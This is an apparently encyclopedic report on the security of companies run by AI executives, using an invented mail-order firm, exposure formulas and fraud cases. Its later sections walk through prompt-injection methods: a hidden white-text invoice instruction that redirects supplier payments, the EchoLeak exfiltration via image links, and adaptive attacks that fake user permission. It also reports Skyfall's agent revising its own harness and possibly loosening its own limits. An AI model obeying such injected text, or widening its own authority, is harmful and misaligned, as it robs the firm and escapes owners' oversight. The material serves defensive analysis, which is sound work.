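# Cybersecurity of companies run by an AI or robot executive: attacks, failures and safeguards

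## What an AI executive is and what control it can hold

An AI executive is an AI system that makes and carries out decisions normally reserved for a company's senior management, such as paying suppliers, setting prices, signing contracts and managing staff. It does not need a robot body. Companies have announced such appointments since at least 2014, though the systems usually received more publicity than actual power. In November 2026 the startup Skyfall AI reported that its software was running three small businesses the company had bought. Putting an AI system in an executive post creates a security problem, because anyone who deceives or takes over the system gains the powers of the post, and the system's own mistakes harm the company as much as a human executive's would.

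All the worked calculations use an invented firm, called the example company. It sells by mail order, employs 40 people and has $2 million in the bank. Its board has put an AI executive in charge of purchasing, prices, supplier contracts and staff. The AI executive can make up to 20 payments an hour of up to $50,000 each, with no limit on the daily total. The board is the system's principal, meaning the person or body whose orders the system should follow.

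### How one payment happens

An AI executive is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot send an email or make a payment on its own. It becomes an agent when the firm connects it to tools, which are functions it can call to do such things. Engineers call the ordinary software between the model and the tools a harness, and it does much of the work that people tend to credit to the model.

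Suppose a carton supplier emails an invoice for $18,400. The harness detects the message and assembles a text for the model to read. The text begins with the board's standing instructions, such as to pay valid invoices by their due date and keep the warehouse in stock. Next are a description of each tool and notes from memory, which are records the agent keeps outside the model. The agent needs these notes because the model itself retains nothing from last week's work. One note might record that this supplier usually bills between $15,000 and $20,000. The email goes in last. All of this must fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time, so the harness must choose which notes to leave out.

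The model processes all of this as one continuous text and writes what comes next. Its first output is a request to look up the purchase order, written as a few lines that name a tool and give its inputs. The harness runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The order matches the invoice, so the model's next output names the payment tool and gives a payee, an account number, an amount and a reference. The harness checks that the amount does not exceed $50,000 and that fewer than 20 payments have gone out in the past hour. Both conditions hold, so it sends the instruction to the bank with a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves to a computer system that its holder may act. The bank's computer checks the credential and the balance, and the money moves. The model then writes a note for memory that it has paid the invoice.

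The agent compared the invoice with the purchase order because the model's output called for it. The board can instruct the model to make that comparison every time, and a capable model will usually comply. But if the model had skipped it, nothing in the software would have blocked the payment. The harness, by contrast, enforces the $50,000 ceiling whatever the model outputs. The bank received only a valid credential, without the email or any reasons for the payment. An outsider can therefore get to the money without going through a human, either by influencing the text that goes into the model or by copying the credential that goes to the bank.

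### Advice, limited action and control

How much this matters depends on how much the company has delegated. In the lightest form of delegation, the system only gives advice. It can recommend a payment but cannot make one, because a human executive must do that with his or her own credential.

A system that acts within limits carries out some decisions itself, while a rule outside the model blocks others until a person approves them. For example, a firm might let the system pay known suppliers up to $500 but send larger payments to the finance manager for approval. Those larger payments have to wait if the manager is away, while the small ones continue.

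The remaining degree is control without routine human approval. People set the goals, can step in, and may read the accounts monthly, but ordinary decisions take effect without them. The example company handles payments this way. Caps limit the size and pace of payments, but no payment within them needs a person's approval.

A company can give an AI different degrees of control for different powers. The same system may advise on hiring, issue refunds within limits and control the advertising budget outright, so a useful assessment of its autonomy must cover each power separately. The AI may also have more control than its written role suggests. If a human executive approves every recommendation within seconds, the AI is in effect making the decisions.

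An AI executive's power depends on its credentials and the limits on their use, not on its title. A purchasing program with no title can empty a company's bank account if it holds the bank credentials, while a robot chief executive without any credentials can only act as a spokesman.

### Appointments with more title than power

In May 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, announced that it had appointed a program named VITAL to its board. VITAL, short for Validating Investment Tool for Advancing Life Sciences, used 50 parameters to assess the risk of investing in biotechnology companies. It used fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth instead of a plain yes or no. An analyst at Aging Analytics, the Bristol company that developed the program, said it did not use machine learning, because companies generally do not disclose the necessary data on funding rounds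 and clinical trials. The human board members used its output and made the investments. Dmitry Kaminskiy, the firm's managing partner, told The Nikkei in 2017 that VITAL was an observer on the board and had no vote. Fortune reported in 2019 that the program was no longer in use.

So VITAL gave advice, but an adviser can still be worth deceiving. The academic Ariel Kyrou made this point in the journal Multitudes in 2015. He imagined VITAL persuading the board to back a startup that appeared to research the diseases of ageing but was a front for terrorist fundraising. The attackers could do this without any credential from the firm, as long as their company's profile scored well.

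According to its own announcement, NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese gaming technology company, appointed an AI-powered virtual executive called Tang Yu as rotating CEO of its flagship subsidiary in August 2022. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO*, a July 2026 article that draws on Forbes, reports that Tang Yu functioned as a decision-support tool and that human executives kept making the major decisions. The article cites no decision that Tang Yu made alone.

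The robot Mika followed the same year at Dictador, a rum producer based in Poland. Hanson Robotics, which also made the better-known humanoid Sophia, built Mika. FOX Business' *'Mika' becomes world's first AI human-like robot CEO* describes a research project between the two companies and calls Mika the "official face" of the brand. Mika's duties on record are modest. IoT World Today's *Humanoid Robot CEO Takes the Lead at Rum Company* lists identifying potential clients and selecting artists to design bottle labels.

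Foodservice and Hospitality's *dictador hires worlds first robot ceo* reproduces Dictador's statement, which made Mika a board member responsible for the Arthouse Spirits DAO and for talking to its members. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group that holds assets in common and governs them through rules in blockchain software. Dictador itself valued this DAO's treasury, a collection of old and rare rums, at over $50 million. Control over that treasury would matter a great deal, but Mika's role does not by itself include the power to sell the rum.

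Dictador itself also limited what its robot, Mika, could decide. In a video interview with Reuters, Mika said it was available around the clock and ready to make executive decisions. But *S-a ajuns departe*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, says that human executives would still make the major decisions, and that Marek Szoldrowski, Dictador's European president, had said Mika would not dismiss any employee. Mika belongs in the advisory category with VITAL and Tang Yu, and its main work is publicity.

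### Skyfall AI's three businesses

Skyfall AI planned to give an AI much more control. In a press release of 20 July 2026, it offered to buy a small software business for up to $1 million and double its revenue within six months "with minimal human oversight". Humans would sign the acquisition documents, set up the initial AI systems, open the bank accounts and payment portals, and file tax and regulatory papers. The AI would run everything else, which PYMNTS lists as pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. It would do so without routine human approval, but humans would still open the accounts, which is the step that creates the credentials.

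The founders were more cautious when speaking to reporters. Co-founder Sam Pasupalak conceded in BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026) that AI could not replicate some human skills, such as managing business relationships. The company was looking to buy a business whose owner ran it alone or with one to five workers, who would receive a departure package, so few relationships would be left to manage. Kaheer Suleman, the technical chief, said in Dagens PS's *Köper hela företaget* that people should always remain responsible to some extent.

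On 9 November 2026, Skyfall introduced Steve, a network of AI agents, and said that Steve had been running two acquired businesses for over two months and a third for a week. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a less flattering account of the results than Skyfall's press release. It reports that monthly revenue rose by 127.7% at one business, which the release gives as "2.3x". At another, revenue was still 3% below its level at the time of purchase, though the release describes it as having "stabilized" after five years of decline. The third was too new to judge.

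Skyfall supplied all of these figures to Stanciuc before the launch. The company withholds the names of the businesses and planned to label them anonymously on its public dashboards, so outsiders cannot check the figures against filed accounts. Even if the figures are exact, one quarter's growth at one small firm cannot show how much of it Steve caused. Skyfall's earlier research gave some reason for doubt. Stanciuc recounts that in late 2025 the company published a theme-park business simulator in which human players did several times better than the leading language-model agents of the time.

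The November release also describes a policy engine. Before an action runs, the engine checks it against an ordered list of rules, considering the type of decision, the spending and the effect on customers. It then runs the action, runs it and notifies the owner, asks the owner for approval, or blocks it. In Skyfall AI's example, an owner lets Steve issue refunds of up to $30 automatically, and the engine holds anything larger until the owner decides.

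On this description, Steve acts within limits, which is one degree less control than in the July plan. How much less it has in practice depends on settings that the release does not give. The $30 refund is an example of what an owner could choose, and nothing indicates that any of the three businesses uses it. If an owner set every rule to "run" or "run and notify", Steve would again have control without routine approval, because a notification arrives after the money has gone. The release is inconsistent about which level of control applies, promising that a human owner makes the "business-critical decisions" but also that five further startups will run "completely autonomously".

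A second and possibly more serious uncertainty is whether Steve can expand its own authority. Steve can revise its own code, instructions, tests and division of labour. Skyfall AI states that these changes must stay within the owner's limits, but in the same release it describes a policy engine that applies both the owner's rules and rules "learnt over time". It does not make clear whether learnt rules can loosen the owner's limits or only tighten them. If they can only tighten them, the arrangement is sound in principle, but otherwise Steve would help set its own authority.

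During one website update, a growth agent assigned the deployment to an engineering agent, which handed it back. The two kept passing the task between them because neither took ownership and one lacked the access to deploy. Steve then revised its own harness so that a coordinating agent resolves such conflicts. Skyfall presents this as an improvement, and it probably was one for getting the website updated. A reviewer would also want to know whether the coordinating agent resolves a conflict by finding an agent that already has access or by giving access to one that doesn't.

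### Who may be a director, and who decides

Software cannot legally serve as a company director in Delaware or the UK. Section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. Section 155 of the UK Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person. Other companies may be able to fill the remaining seats because a company is a legal person, but software cannot because it is neither a natural nor a legal person. Hong Kong's rules are similar, which is why Simon Sharwood of The Register could dismiss VITAL's appointment as cosmetic within days of the announcement.

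These provisions govern seats on the board, not the work that boards routinely delegate. A board that gives software a bank credential has not legally appointed anyone. The example company can therefore have a full set of human directors, file every form correctly and still leave all its payments to software.

Practical control then shifts for ordinary reasons, such as speed. At the permitted 20 payments an hour, a director who wanted to check each one would have three minutes per payment and no time for other work. Amazon tested software that had no job title but directed staff at about that pace, reassigning warehouse workers between tasks every three minutes. According to Dagens PS, several managers asked engineers during the test to switch it off because it ignored individual workers' strengths and weaknesses. Amazon replied that the complaints came from a few managers early in the test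 and do not reflect how the system works today.

Another reason is that directors depend on the AI executive for information. A director who relies on it for sales figures, the list of suppliers and contract summaries will tend to reach the conclusions those summaries support. After six months of sensible orders from the system, staff also get out of the habit of asking who approved them. Suleman's condition that people remain responsible does not prevent this, because directors can be answerable for decisions they no longer make.

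Some companies already use AI agents in finance without appointing an AI executive. Nearly 7% of chief financial officers at large US companies were using AI agents in live finance processes by July 2026, and another 5% were running pilots, according to survey figures in PYMNTS. These agents handle structured, repetitive tasks under clear rules, so most of them probably act within limits. However, a limit can be changed through a single setting, without a board vote unless the company requires one.

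Least privilege is an old security rule that limits delegation by giving a user or program only the access its task requires. If the largest invoice the example company ever receives is $20,000, a payment limit of $50,000 breaks the rule, because the extra $30,000 has no business use and only increases the possible loss from theft or error. The rule can also slow work. Missing access kept Skyfall's two agents going over a website update without making progress, and delays like this tempt people to widen access.

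Separation of duties is the rule that no single person or system can both start and approve a sensitive action. Before the example company had an AI executive, a purchasing clerk entered each payment and the finance manager released it, so a thief had to fool or bribe two people. The AI executive now does both jobs with one credential. By giving it both jobs, the directors removed the check by a second person without ever voting to do so.

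## Listing its powers and estimating what an attacker could take

The example company's directors may have handed over other powers without a vote, as they did with payment approval. Before they can judge any safeguard, they need a threat model, which is a written account of what a system can do, who might misuse it and how much harm could follow. For example, a strict check on payments achieves little if a thief can get the same money through payroll.

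### Four questions about each power

The list of powers should start from the tools and credentials, because a job description leaves some powers out. A reviewer goes through every tool the model can use through the harness and every account it can open with its credentials, and writes down what each one allows. For each power, the reviewer asks what it can affect, whether the company can undo the act, who can influence its use, and how soon someone would notice misuse.

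Identifying who can influence each of the executive's powers takes the most work. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. An AI executive is vulnerable to this because outsiders write much of the text it acts on. Some of them may try prompt injection, which means placing instructions in that text so that the agent obeys them as if they came from a principal. The people who can influence payments therefore include everyone who can email the company an invoice.

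*From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists confused-deputy attacks among the threats that appear once an agent has tools, and also describes chains of actions that look harmless one at a time. At the example company, the AI executive might update a supplier's bank details on Monday and pay that supplier's genuine invoice on Thursday. Both actions are routine, but if the new account is a thief's, the thief gets the money. So the list of powers must include those that don't move money themselves, such as editing supplier records.

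An attack can also cause harm far from where it entered the system. A false statement in an email can become a note in the AI's memory and affect a payment weeks later. A reviewer who records only "email" or only "payments" will miss how the two are connected. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, recommends recording several things about each threat together, including the part of the system it affects, the boundary it crosses and the security property it violates.

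The table below applies the four questions to five powers of the example company's AI executive. The directors knowingly granted the first four. Suppose the executive also has a fifth, the power to change its own tools, because the engineer who installed it left that setting on to save himself work. Suppose too that the directors read the accounts once a month.

| Power | What it can affect | Can the company undo it? | Who can influence it? | How soon would someone notice misuse? |
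|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | The $2 million in the bank | Only if a bank freezes the money before the thief moves it on | Suppliers, anyone who can email an invoice, anyone with the bank credential | When the bank queries a transfer or a real supplier chases its money; otherwise at the monthly review |
| Prices | Profit on every order, and customers' trust | The price, in minutes; goods already shipped, rarely | Customers, rivals whose prices it follows, staff who enter costs | Within hours if orders jump; perhaps months if the change is small |
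| Payroll | The wages and personal data of 40 people | An overpayment, usually; a diverted wage, only like any other payment; leaked data, never | Staff, and anyone who can pose as one of them | On payday for missing wages; much later for an invented employee |
| Contracts | Debts and duties lasting months or years | Only if the other side agrees or a court does | Suppliers, landlords, brokers | When the first bill or delivery arrives |
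| Changes to its own tools | All the other powers, and possibly the limits on them | The settings, if someone kept a clean copy; acts in the meantime, no | System administrators, software vendors, authors of any text it reads | Possibly never, if the change also alters the records |

Banks can sometimes freeze a stolen payment. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports of online crime, has a team that asks them to do so. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the team did this in 3,900 cases in 2025 and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. That rate probably overstates a typical victim's chances, because the process depends on a prompt report and these cases were few compared with the more than one million complaints the FBI received that year. Returning frozen money to the victim still takes further steps.

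A firm can report fraud promptly only if someone notices it, which can take a long time even in a small firm. HeadTopics' *Cybercrime shifts to con jobs as small businesses lose millions* describes a case at Abtron Electric and Automation, an eight-person contractor in Ontario. Fraudsters joined its email thread with a long-standing supplier, using an address with one extra letter, and asked for payments to a different account. The owner's wife, who is also his business partner, made five payments over nearly two months and realised what had happened only when an email bounced. The firm lost $36,070 and has recovered none of it.

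Larger firms have more staff to watch the accounts but may still respond slowly. In a survey of 250 senior US finance executives by the vendor Trustpair, 45% said their company had taken multiple days to respond to a single attack, according to BetaNews' *Finance teams know AI-powered fraud is growing*. Trustpair has a commercial interest in the problem. Even so, a reviewer who enters "one hour" in the last column of the table should have to name who would notice the attack and what they would see.

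### Who would attack, and what they want

Attackers want money, secrets, sabotage or lasting control. Lasting control, or a takeover, means that someone who is not a principal can repeatedly decide what the AI executive does. A thief with this control can take $3,000 a week for years through payments that resemble ordinary bills, instead of emptying the account at once.

Customers, suppliers and staff all have legitimate reasons to write to the AI executive, which makes them hard to shut out. A dishonest customer mostly wants a refund or discount he is not owed. The sums are small, but a trick that works for one customer can spread to thousands of others through an online forum. Suppliers have more to gain. They know the size of a normal invoice and when a contract expires, so a dishonest one can pad a bill by a plausible amount or push for a long renewal on bad terms. An employee may want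 extra pay or a better shift. One who expects to lose his job may prefer to do damage, and he knows which orders the warehouse cannot do without.

Fraud gangs have no relationship with the company, so they pose as a supplier or a director, as at Abtron. Automation lets them try many more firms. In October 2026 the security company Straiker alleged that criminals had used AI agents against more than 400 financial organisations in Latin America. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* cautions that this is the number of targets, not successful break-ins, and that nobody has independently verified the findings for all of them. Even so, if an attempt costs almost nothing, a mail-order firm with $2 million in the bank is worth attacking.

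A rival would be more interested in secrets, such as what the company pays for its stock or which products it will discount next month. It might also try sabotage that takes little effort. If the AI executive matches competitors' prices, a rival can advertise a low price it does not intend to honour, and the example company will cut its own price to match.

North Korea has a reason to target even a firm of 40 people. Its government has reportedly sent thousands of IT workers abroad to get remote jobs under false pretences, and their wages help pay for its weapons programme. The FBI identified dozens of victim companies from complaints and also observed workers using their access to steal company data. An AI executive that hires remote staff could hire one of these workers, giving the North Korean government both income and access to the company's systems.

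System administrators are in the strongest position because they do not have to deceive the model. They hold the credentials and can rewrite its instructions, its tools and often the records of what it did. Most administrators are honest, but an outsider who steals an administrator's password gets the same access. The table should therefore name every administrator, including those at the outside companies that host the model and the harness.

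### The exposure formula

Exposure is the most that a company can lose through one power before someone notices and stops it. For a power that works by repeated actions, a simple formula gives a first estimate:

**exposure = amount per action × actions per hour × hours until stopped, capped by what is there to take**

If someone stops the AI executive's payments after two hours, an attacker could take $50,000 × 20 payments an hour × 2 hours = $2 million from the example company. Each of the forty payments would be within the limits the board approved, and together they would empty the bank account.

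Two hours is optimistic for a board that reads the accounts monthly, but a slower response would not increase the loss, because nothing would remain to steal. A monitoring system that cut the response time from three days to three hours would therefore save the example company nothing against a thief working at full speed. Cutting it to 30 minutes would reduce the estimated loss to ten payments, or $500,000.

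Even that figure is too low, because the formula assumes an even pace, which a thief would not keep. The hourly limit allows bursts, so an attacker can send 20 payments in the first minute, wait for the hour to pass and send 20 more. Half the money is gone before anyone could respond, and the rest follows just over an hour after the first payment. The FBI describes similar bursts in thefts from hijacked accounts, with 50 or more transfers leaving at the same time for different recipients at several banks. A careful estimate should use both the hourly rate and the largest burst the software permits.

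The cap also needs checking, because new orders bring in money every day and the bank may allow an overdraft. With a $300,000 overdraft, an attacker could take $2.3 million, and the company would owe part of that to its bank.

Contracts do not fit the formula, because a company can promise money it doesn't have. Suppose a supplier tricks the AI executive into a three-year agreement at $100,000 a month. That single action commits the company to $3.6 million, which is more than its bank balance. The company might persuade a court to cancel the agreement, but it would have to pay lawyers and find other stock in the meantime. For contracts, the reviewer should record the largest commitment that one signature can create.

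The formula fails for secrets because they have no amount per action. An attacker can copy the customer list in seconds, and because the original stays in place, the company may not notice the loss. Stopping the system afterwards does not take the copy back. The formula also fails for changes to tools, since these can alter its inputs. If an attacker gets the payment ceiling raised to $500,000, four payments are enough to empty the account.

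Exposure measures how bad a successful attack could be, but not how likely one is or how the loss would affect the company afterward. If a theft emptied its account, the example company could not pay its 40 employees or buy stock, and it might fail where a richer firm would survive.

### Human executives are deceived too

Criminals already use false payment requests to steal from companies run by people. In business email compromise, a fraudster takes over or imitates a trusted person's email account, or another channel such as a phone number, to get a company to send money. The FBI received 24,768 complaints of it in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Only investment fraud caused larger total losses that year. In 2024, the FBI received 21,442 complaints of business email compromise, with losses of $2.77 billion.

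These totals are probably too low because they include only what victims report, and CyberScoop points out that an unknown number never do. Canada's anti-fraud centre guesses that only 5–10% of fraud is reported to it, according to HeadTopics. The FBI's figures on criminals' use of AI are even less reliable. Only 135 of the business email complaints, with losses of $30.3 million, mentioned AI, but victims can mention it only if they recognise it, and a well-written email doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote it.

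Fraudsters can sometimes use an executive's real account instead of imitating the executive. In *Your email knows where your money is*, Chadha describes a simulation by the security firm Barracuda in which the attacker took over a chief executive's mailbox, found a pending payment of $247,500 and asked the finance team to change the account details. The team complied because the request came from the right address and concerned a real transaction. This was a vendor's demonstration, but it shows that human executives also have credentials to steal.

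The best-known recent case is the theft from Arup, a British engineering firm with over 18,000 employees. In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in the UK, about a secret transaction. He was suspicious, so the fraudsters invited him to a video conference with what looked like the finance chief and other colleagues. He put aside his doubts after the call, according to Fortune (2024).

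The colleagues on the screen were deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people. In the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, the Secretary for Security told legislators that police believe the fraudsters made the video in advance from public clips of the finance chief. A recording cannot answer questions, so the fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining orders by instant message. The South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam* reports that the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, totalling HK$200 million ($25.6 million). He learned of the fraud only when he later contacted headquarters, according to the Macao government.

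The thieves who stole from Arup needed one person with the authority to pay and a story he would believe. They did not break into the company's computers. In the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025), Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, said he would call the method "technology-enhanced social engineering". An AI executive with the power to make payments gives thieves the same opportunity.

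### Whether a machine is the worse risk

Software has some advantages over a person at resisting fraud. It does not get tired, and it is not embarrassed to question a superior. It can also compare every payee's account number with the one on file, which would have flagged the first of Abtron's five payments.

Some survey evidence supports automatic checks. PYMNTS's *Accounts Payable Fraud in the Age of AI* covers 150 US finance executives. Among teams with mostly or somewhat automated verification, 65% reported stopping at least 90% of fraud attempts before a loss. But the executives were rating their own departments and could not count frauds they had missed. PYMNTS also ran the survey with a vendor, Bottomline.

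This is evidence for fixed rules in the harness, not for a language model's judgement, which a persuasive email may sway. A company with human managers can install the same rules, so the advantage doesn't depend on who is in charge.

Attackers can try repeatedly. Suppose a false invoice has a 1% chance of deceiving the AI executive, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. A finance manager would be on guard after the third strange invoice, but an agent with no record of the earlier attempts in its context window treats each one as the first. Real attempts are not fully independent, and the harness can count failures and raise an alarm if someone builds in that feature.

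An attacker may not have to practise on the company. Many firms use the same few models, so he can rent one, test messages on it privately and send only the version that worked, which he could not do with a human finance manager. A trick that fools one person in ten is very unlikely to fool ten separate managers, but ten copies of one model with similar instructions may well all fall for it. Differences in tools and instructions reduce this risk, though it is hard to estimate by how much. The experiments reviewed by Baek and colleagues mostly tested attacks on single agents, with less work on groups of agents or on attacks that unfold over a long period.

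None of this shows whether a person or a model is more likely to believe a given false request, and the FBI's figures can't show it either, because they count complaints rather than attempts. The case against the AI is much stronger once a deception has succeeded. Arup's employee made 15 transfers over about a week, during which a chance conversation with headquarters could have exposed the fraud. The example company's AI executive could send 15 payments within a minute, without a colleague having to release them. The board chose the AI's limits and could remove most of this difference by changing them.

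## Protecting it from instructions hidden in what it reads

Most of the people who can influence how an AI executive uses its powers have no credentials and can only send it text, but they can hide instructions in that text, an attack called prompt injection. Anthropic says every web page, embedded document and advertisement that a browsing agent loads could carry such instructions. So could the job applications, delivery notes and customer complaints in a company's inbox.

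### Why the model has no firm boundary

Programmers found a dependable fix for a similar problem in older software by separating commands from data. When a web shop looks up a customer by name, it can send the database the command and the name separately, so the database treats the name as data even if a visitor has typed a command into the name field. A language model has no separate input for data, because the harness gives it the board's instructions and the supplier's email as one text. Reddy and Gujral (2025) make this comparison in *EchoLeak* and conclude that format checks cannot reliably stop prompt injection, because ordinary language has no fixed structure to check.

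Developers train models to give the board's instructions more weight than text in an email, but this is a learned tendency that nothing in the software enforces. The harness can also put labels around outside text, but the labels are text too, so an attacker can imitate them.

The company also can't strip all instructions from its incoming mail, because business mail is full of them. An invoice, for example, is an instruction to pay a certain sum into a certain account by a certain date. Whether it is genuine or fraudulent depends on whether the sender has the right to ask for the money, which the company can't determine from the wording.

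Hidden instructions can turn an AI executive into a "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its authority for someone else. Ordinary access control checks who is making a request. When the AI executive asks to edit a supplier's record, the harness confirms that it has permission but does not check whether the request originated in a thief's instructions. The thief therefore needs no access of his own, and each power the board gives the AI executive makes it a more valuable target. A program that could only report stock levels might be just as easy to fool, but a thief would gain little by fooling it.

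### One false invoice, step by step

Suppose a thief reads the name of the example company's carton supplier off a delivery box and emails an invoice in the supplier's name for a small, believable amount. The invoice also contains a passage, meant for the software that processes it, that presents a change of bank account as a routine step. The passage could be in white type on a white page, so a person who opened the file would see an ordinary invoice.

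The harness extracts the text and puts it in the context window next to the board's instruction to pay valid invoices. The model finds no purchase order for this invoice and doesn't pay it, but it writes a call to the tool that edits supplier records, with the new account number. The $50,000 ceiling doesn't apply because no money is moving. The model then adds a note to memory that the supplier has changed banks.

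On Thursday the real supplier bills the company $18,400 for a real delivery. The invoice matches its purchase order and the amount is under the ceiling, so the harness sends the payment to the account on file, which is now the thief's. A fixed rule that compares the payee's account with the company's records would not catch this, because the records are wrong. The company may not discover the fraud until the supplier asks for its money, and by then it may have paid a second invoice the same way.

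The company can try to stop a hidden instruction before the text reaches the model, inside the model, or between the model's output and the tool. It can also require someone else to approve the change, which is one of the limits on the executive's authority.

### The EchoLeak flaw

In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found a flaw, later named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. The attacker only had to send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about something confidential, it retrieved the email along with the internal documents and followed the instructions.

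Copilot could not send emails by itself, but the instructions led it to put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's software tried to load the image, it sent those details to the attacker. The employee did not have to click on anything and would have seen at most a broken picture.

Three safeguards failed in turn. The email read like a normal request to a colleague, so Microsoft's injection filter passed it. A second filter removed outside links but missed one way of writing them. A list of permitted web domains should have stopped the image from loading, but the attack went through a Microsoft service that was on the list. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the details became public in June, and Reddy and Gujral report no evidence that criminals had used it. EchoLeak shows that the attack was possible in a commercial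 product, but not how common such attacks are. It also gives the example company a reason to look for ways data could leave that do not appear in the list of tools.

### How often attacks succeed

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's test results, includes a prompt injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, compared with 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published this comparison, in which its own model did best.

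Opus 5 did even better as a browser agent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios. The true success rate may still be above zero. If the scenarios were a random sample, a rate of 2.3% would produce no successes in 129 scenarios about one time in 20. The same article also cites OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

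Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. It also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. OpenAI has published less information that a buyer could use. According to VentureBeat, the injection tests in its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link a model to services such as email.

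A buyer should also ask which safeguards were in place during the test. VentureBeat reports that attacks on an earlier model, Opus 4.8, working as a browser agent, succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without added safeguards and 0.5% with them. A company that connects the same model to its own harness may not get those safeguards. The results also go out of date quickly, so the board needs the figures for the exact version the company runs. Anthropic followed Opus 5.5 with another model in November, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

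### What repetition does to a small chance

Repeated attempts make even a success rate far below 1% dangerous. If *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one success is:

**1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds passes 50% at attempt 693 and reaches about 63% after 1,000 attempts and 99% after 5,000. A gang that sent the example company 20 false invoices a day would reach 1,000 in 50 days. A thousand strangers who each tried once would have the same combined chance of success.

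A rate of 0.1% is close to the best published results. If each of the 15 attempts in the Gray Swan test had the same independent chance of success, the 2.0% figure for Opus 5 would mean about 0.13% per attempt. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be 74%. But the test stopped at 15 attempts, and real attempts don't all have the same independent chance of success.

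The formula assumes that each attempt is independent of the others and has the same chance of success. We can check this against several published tests that report success rates for both a single attempt and many attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for Opus 4.5 after one, 10 and 100 attempts. VentureBeat gives figures for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen without safeguards. The last row of the table comes from a 2026 experiment with an email assistant, in which the attacker rewrote the message after seeing each attempt fail.

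| Test | Success on one attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen control | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Email assistant, attacker who adapts | 0.67% (fixed emails) | Up to 45 | 26% | 96.7% |

In the first four rows the formula overestimates the success rate, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. Suppose one of ten kinds of trick works 1% of the time and the other nine never work. The average success rate is still 0.1%, but an attacker who picks one kind at random and repeats it has at most a 10% chance of succeeding, even after 5,000 attempts.

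An attacker who learns drops the tricks that fail and improves the ones that nearly work, so his success rate rises. The last row shows how large this effect can be. A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety, and repeating the same attacks more often doesn't make it much stronger.

### Attackers who adapt

The email experiment comes from *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026). A user asked an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to summarise some emails but did not authorise it to send any. A second copy of the same model played the attacker. It knew the assistant's standing instructions and tried to write an email that would make the assistant send a message anyway. In each of 150 scenarios, the attacker had three separate runs of up to 15 rewrites each.

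The unimproved emails had worked in one of 150 scenarios, while the attacker succeeded in 96.7% of them. Its most common method was to invent an earlier message in which the user gave permission, which the assistant accepted as the user's own words. Repetition explains only part of the gap, because the attacker's first email worked in 61.4% of cases. Fitting the story to the target probably mattered more than the number of attempts.

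The emails also worked on models they weren't written for. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian sent the best ones unchanged to other assistants and succeeded 63.3% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 92.6% with Gemini 3 Pro. An attacker who practises in private may therefore not need to know which model the company uses. However, these were simulated assistants with one action to misuse, and the attacker could read their instructions, which a stranger would usually have to guess.

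Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test of this kind in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had been reported to stop nearly all attacks. Some of the team's programs proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next proposal. The team also held an online contest with over 500 human participants. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

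The researchers gave their programs plenty of computing power and sometimes let them see a filter's confidence score, which a thief would not normally have. The results from human contestants largely offset this objection. Even with limited information, the contestants together succeeded in every case in a selected set, compared with 69% for the main automated method. Baek and colleagues also found that few researchers test defences against attackers who adapt. If a vendor offers the example company a product that blocks 99% of attacks, the directors should ask whether the attackers in its tests knew about the product.

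### Filters

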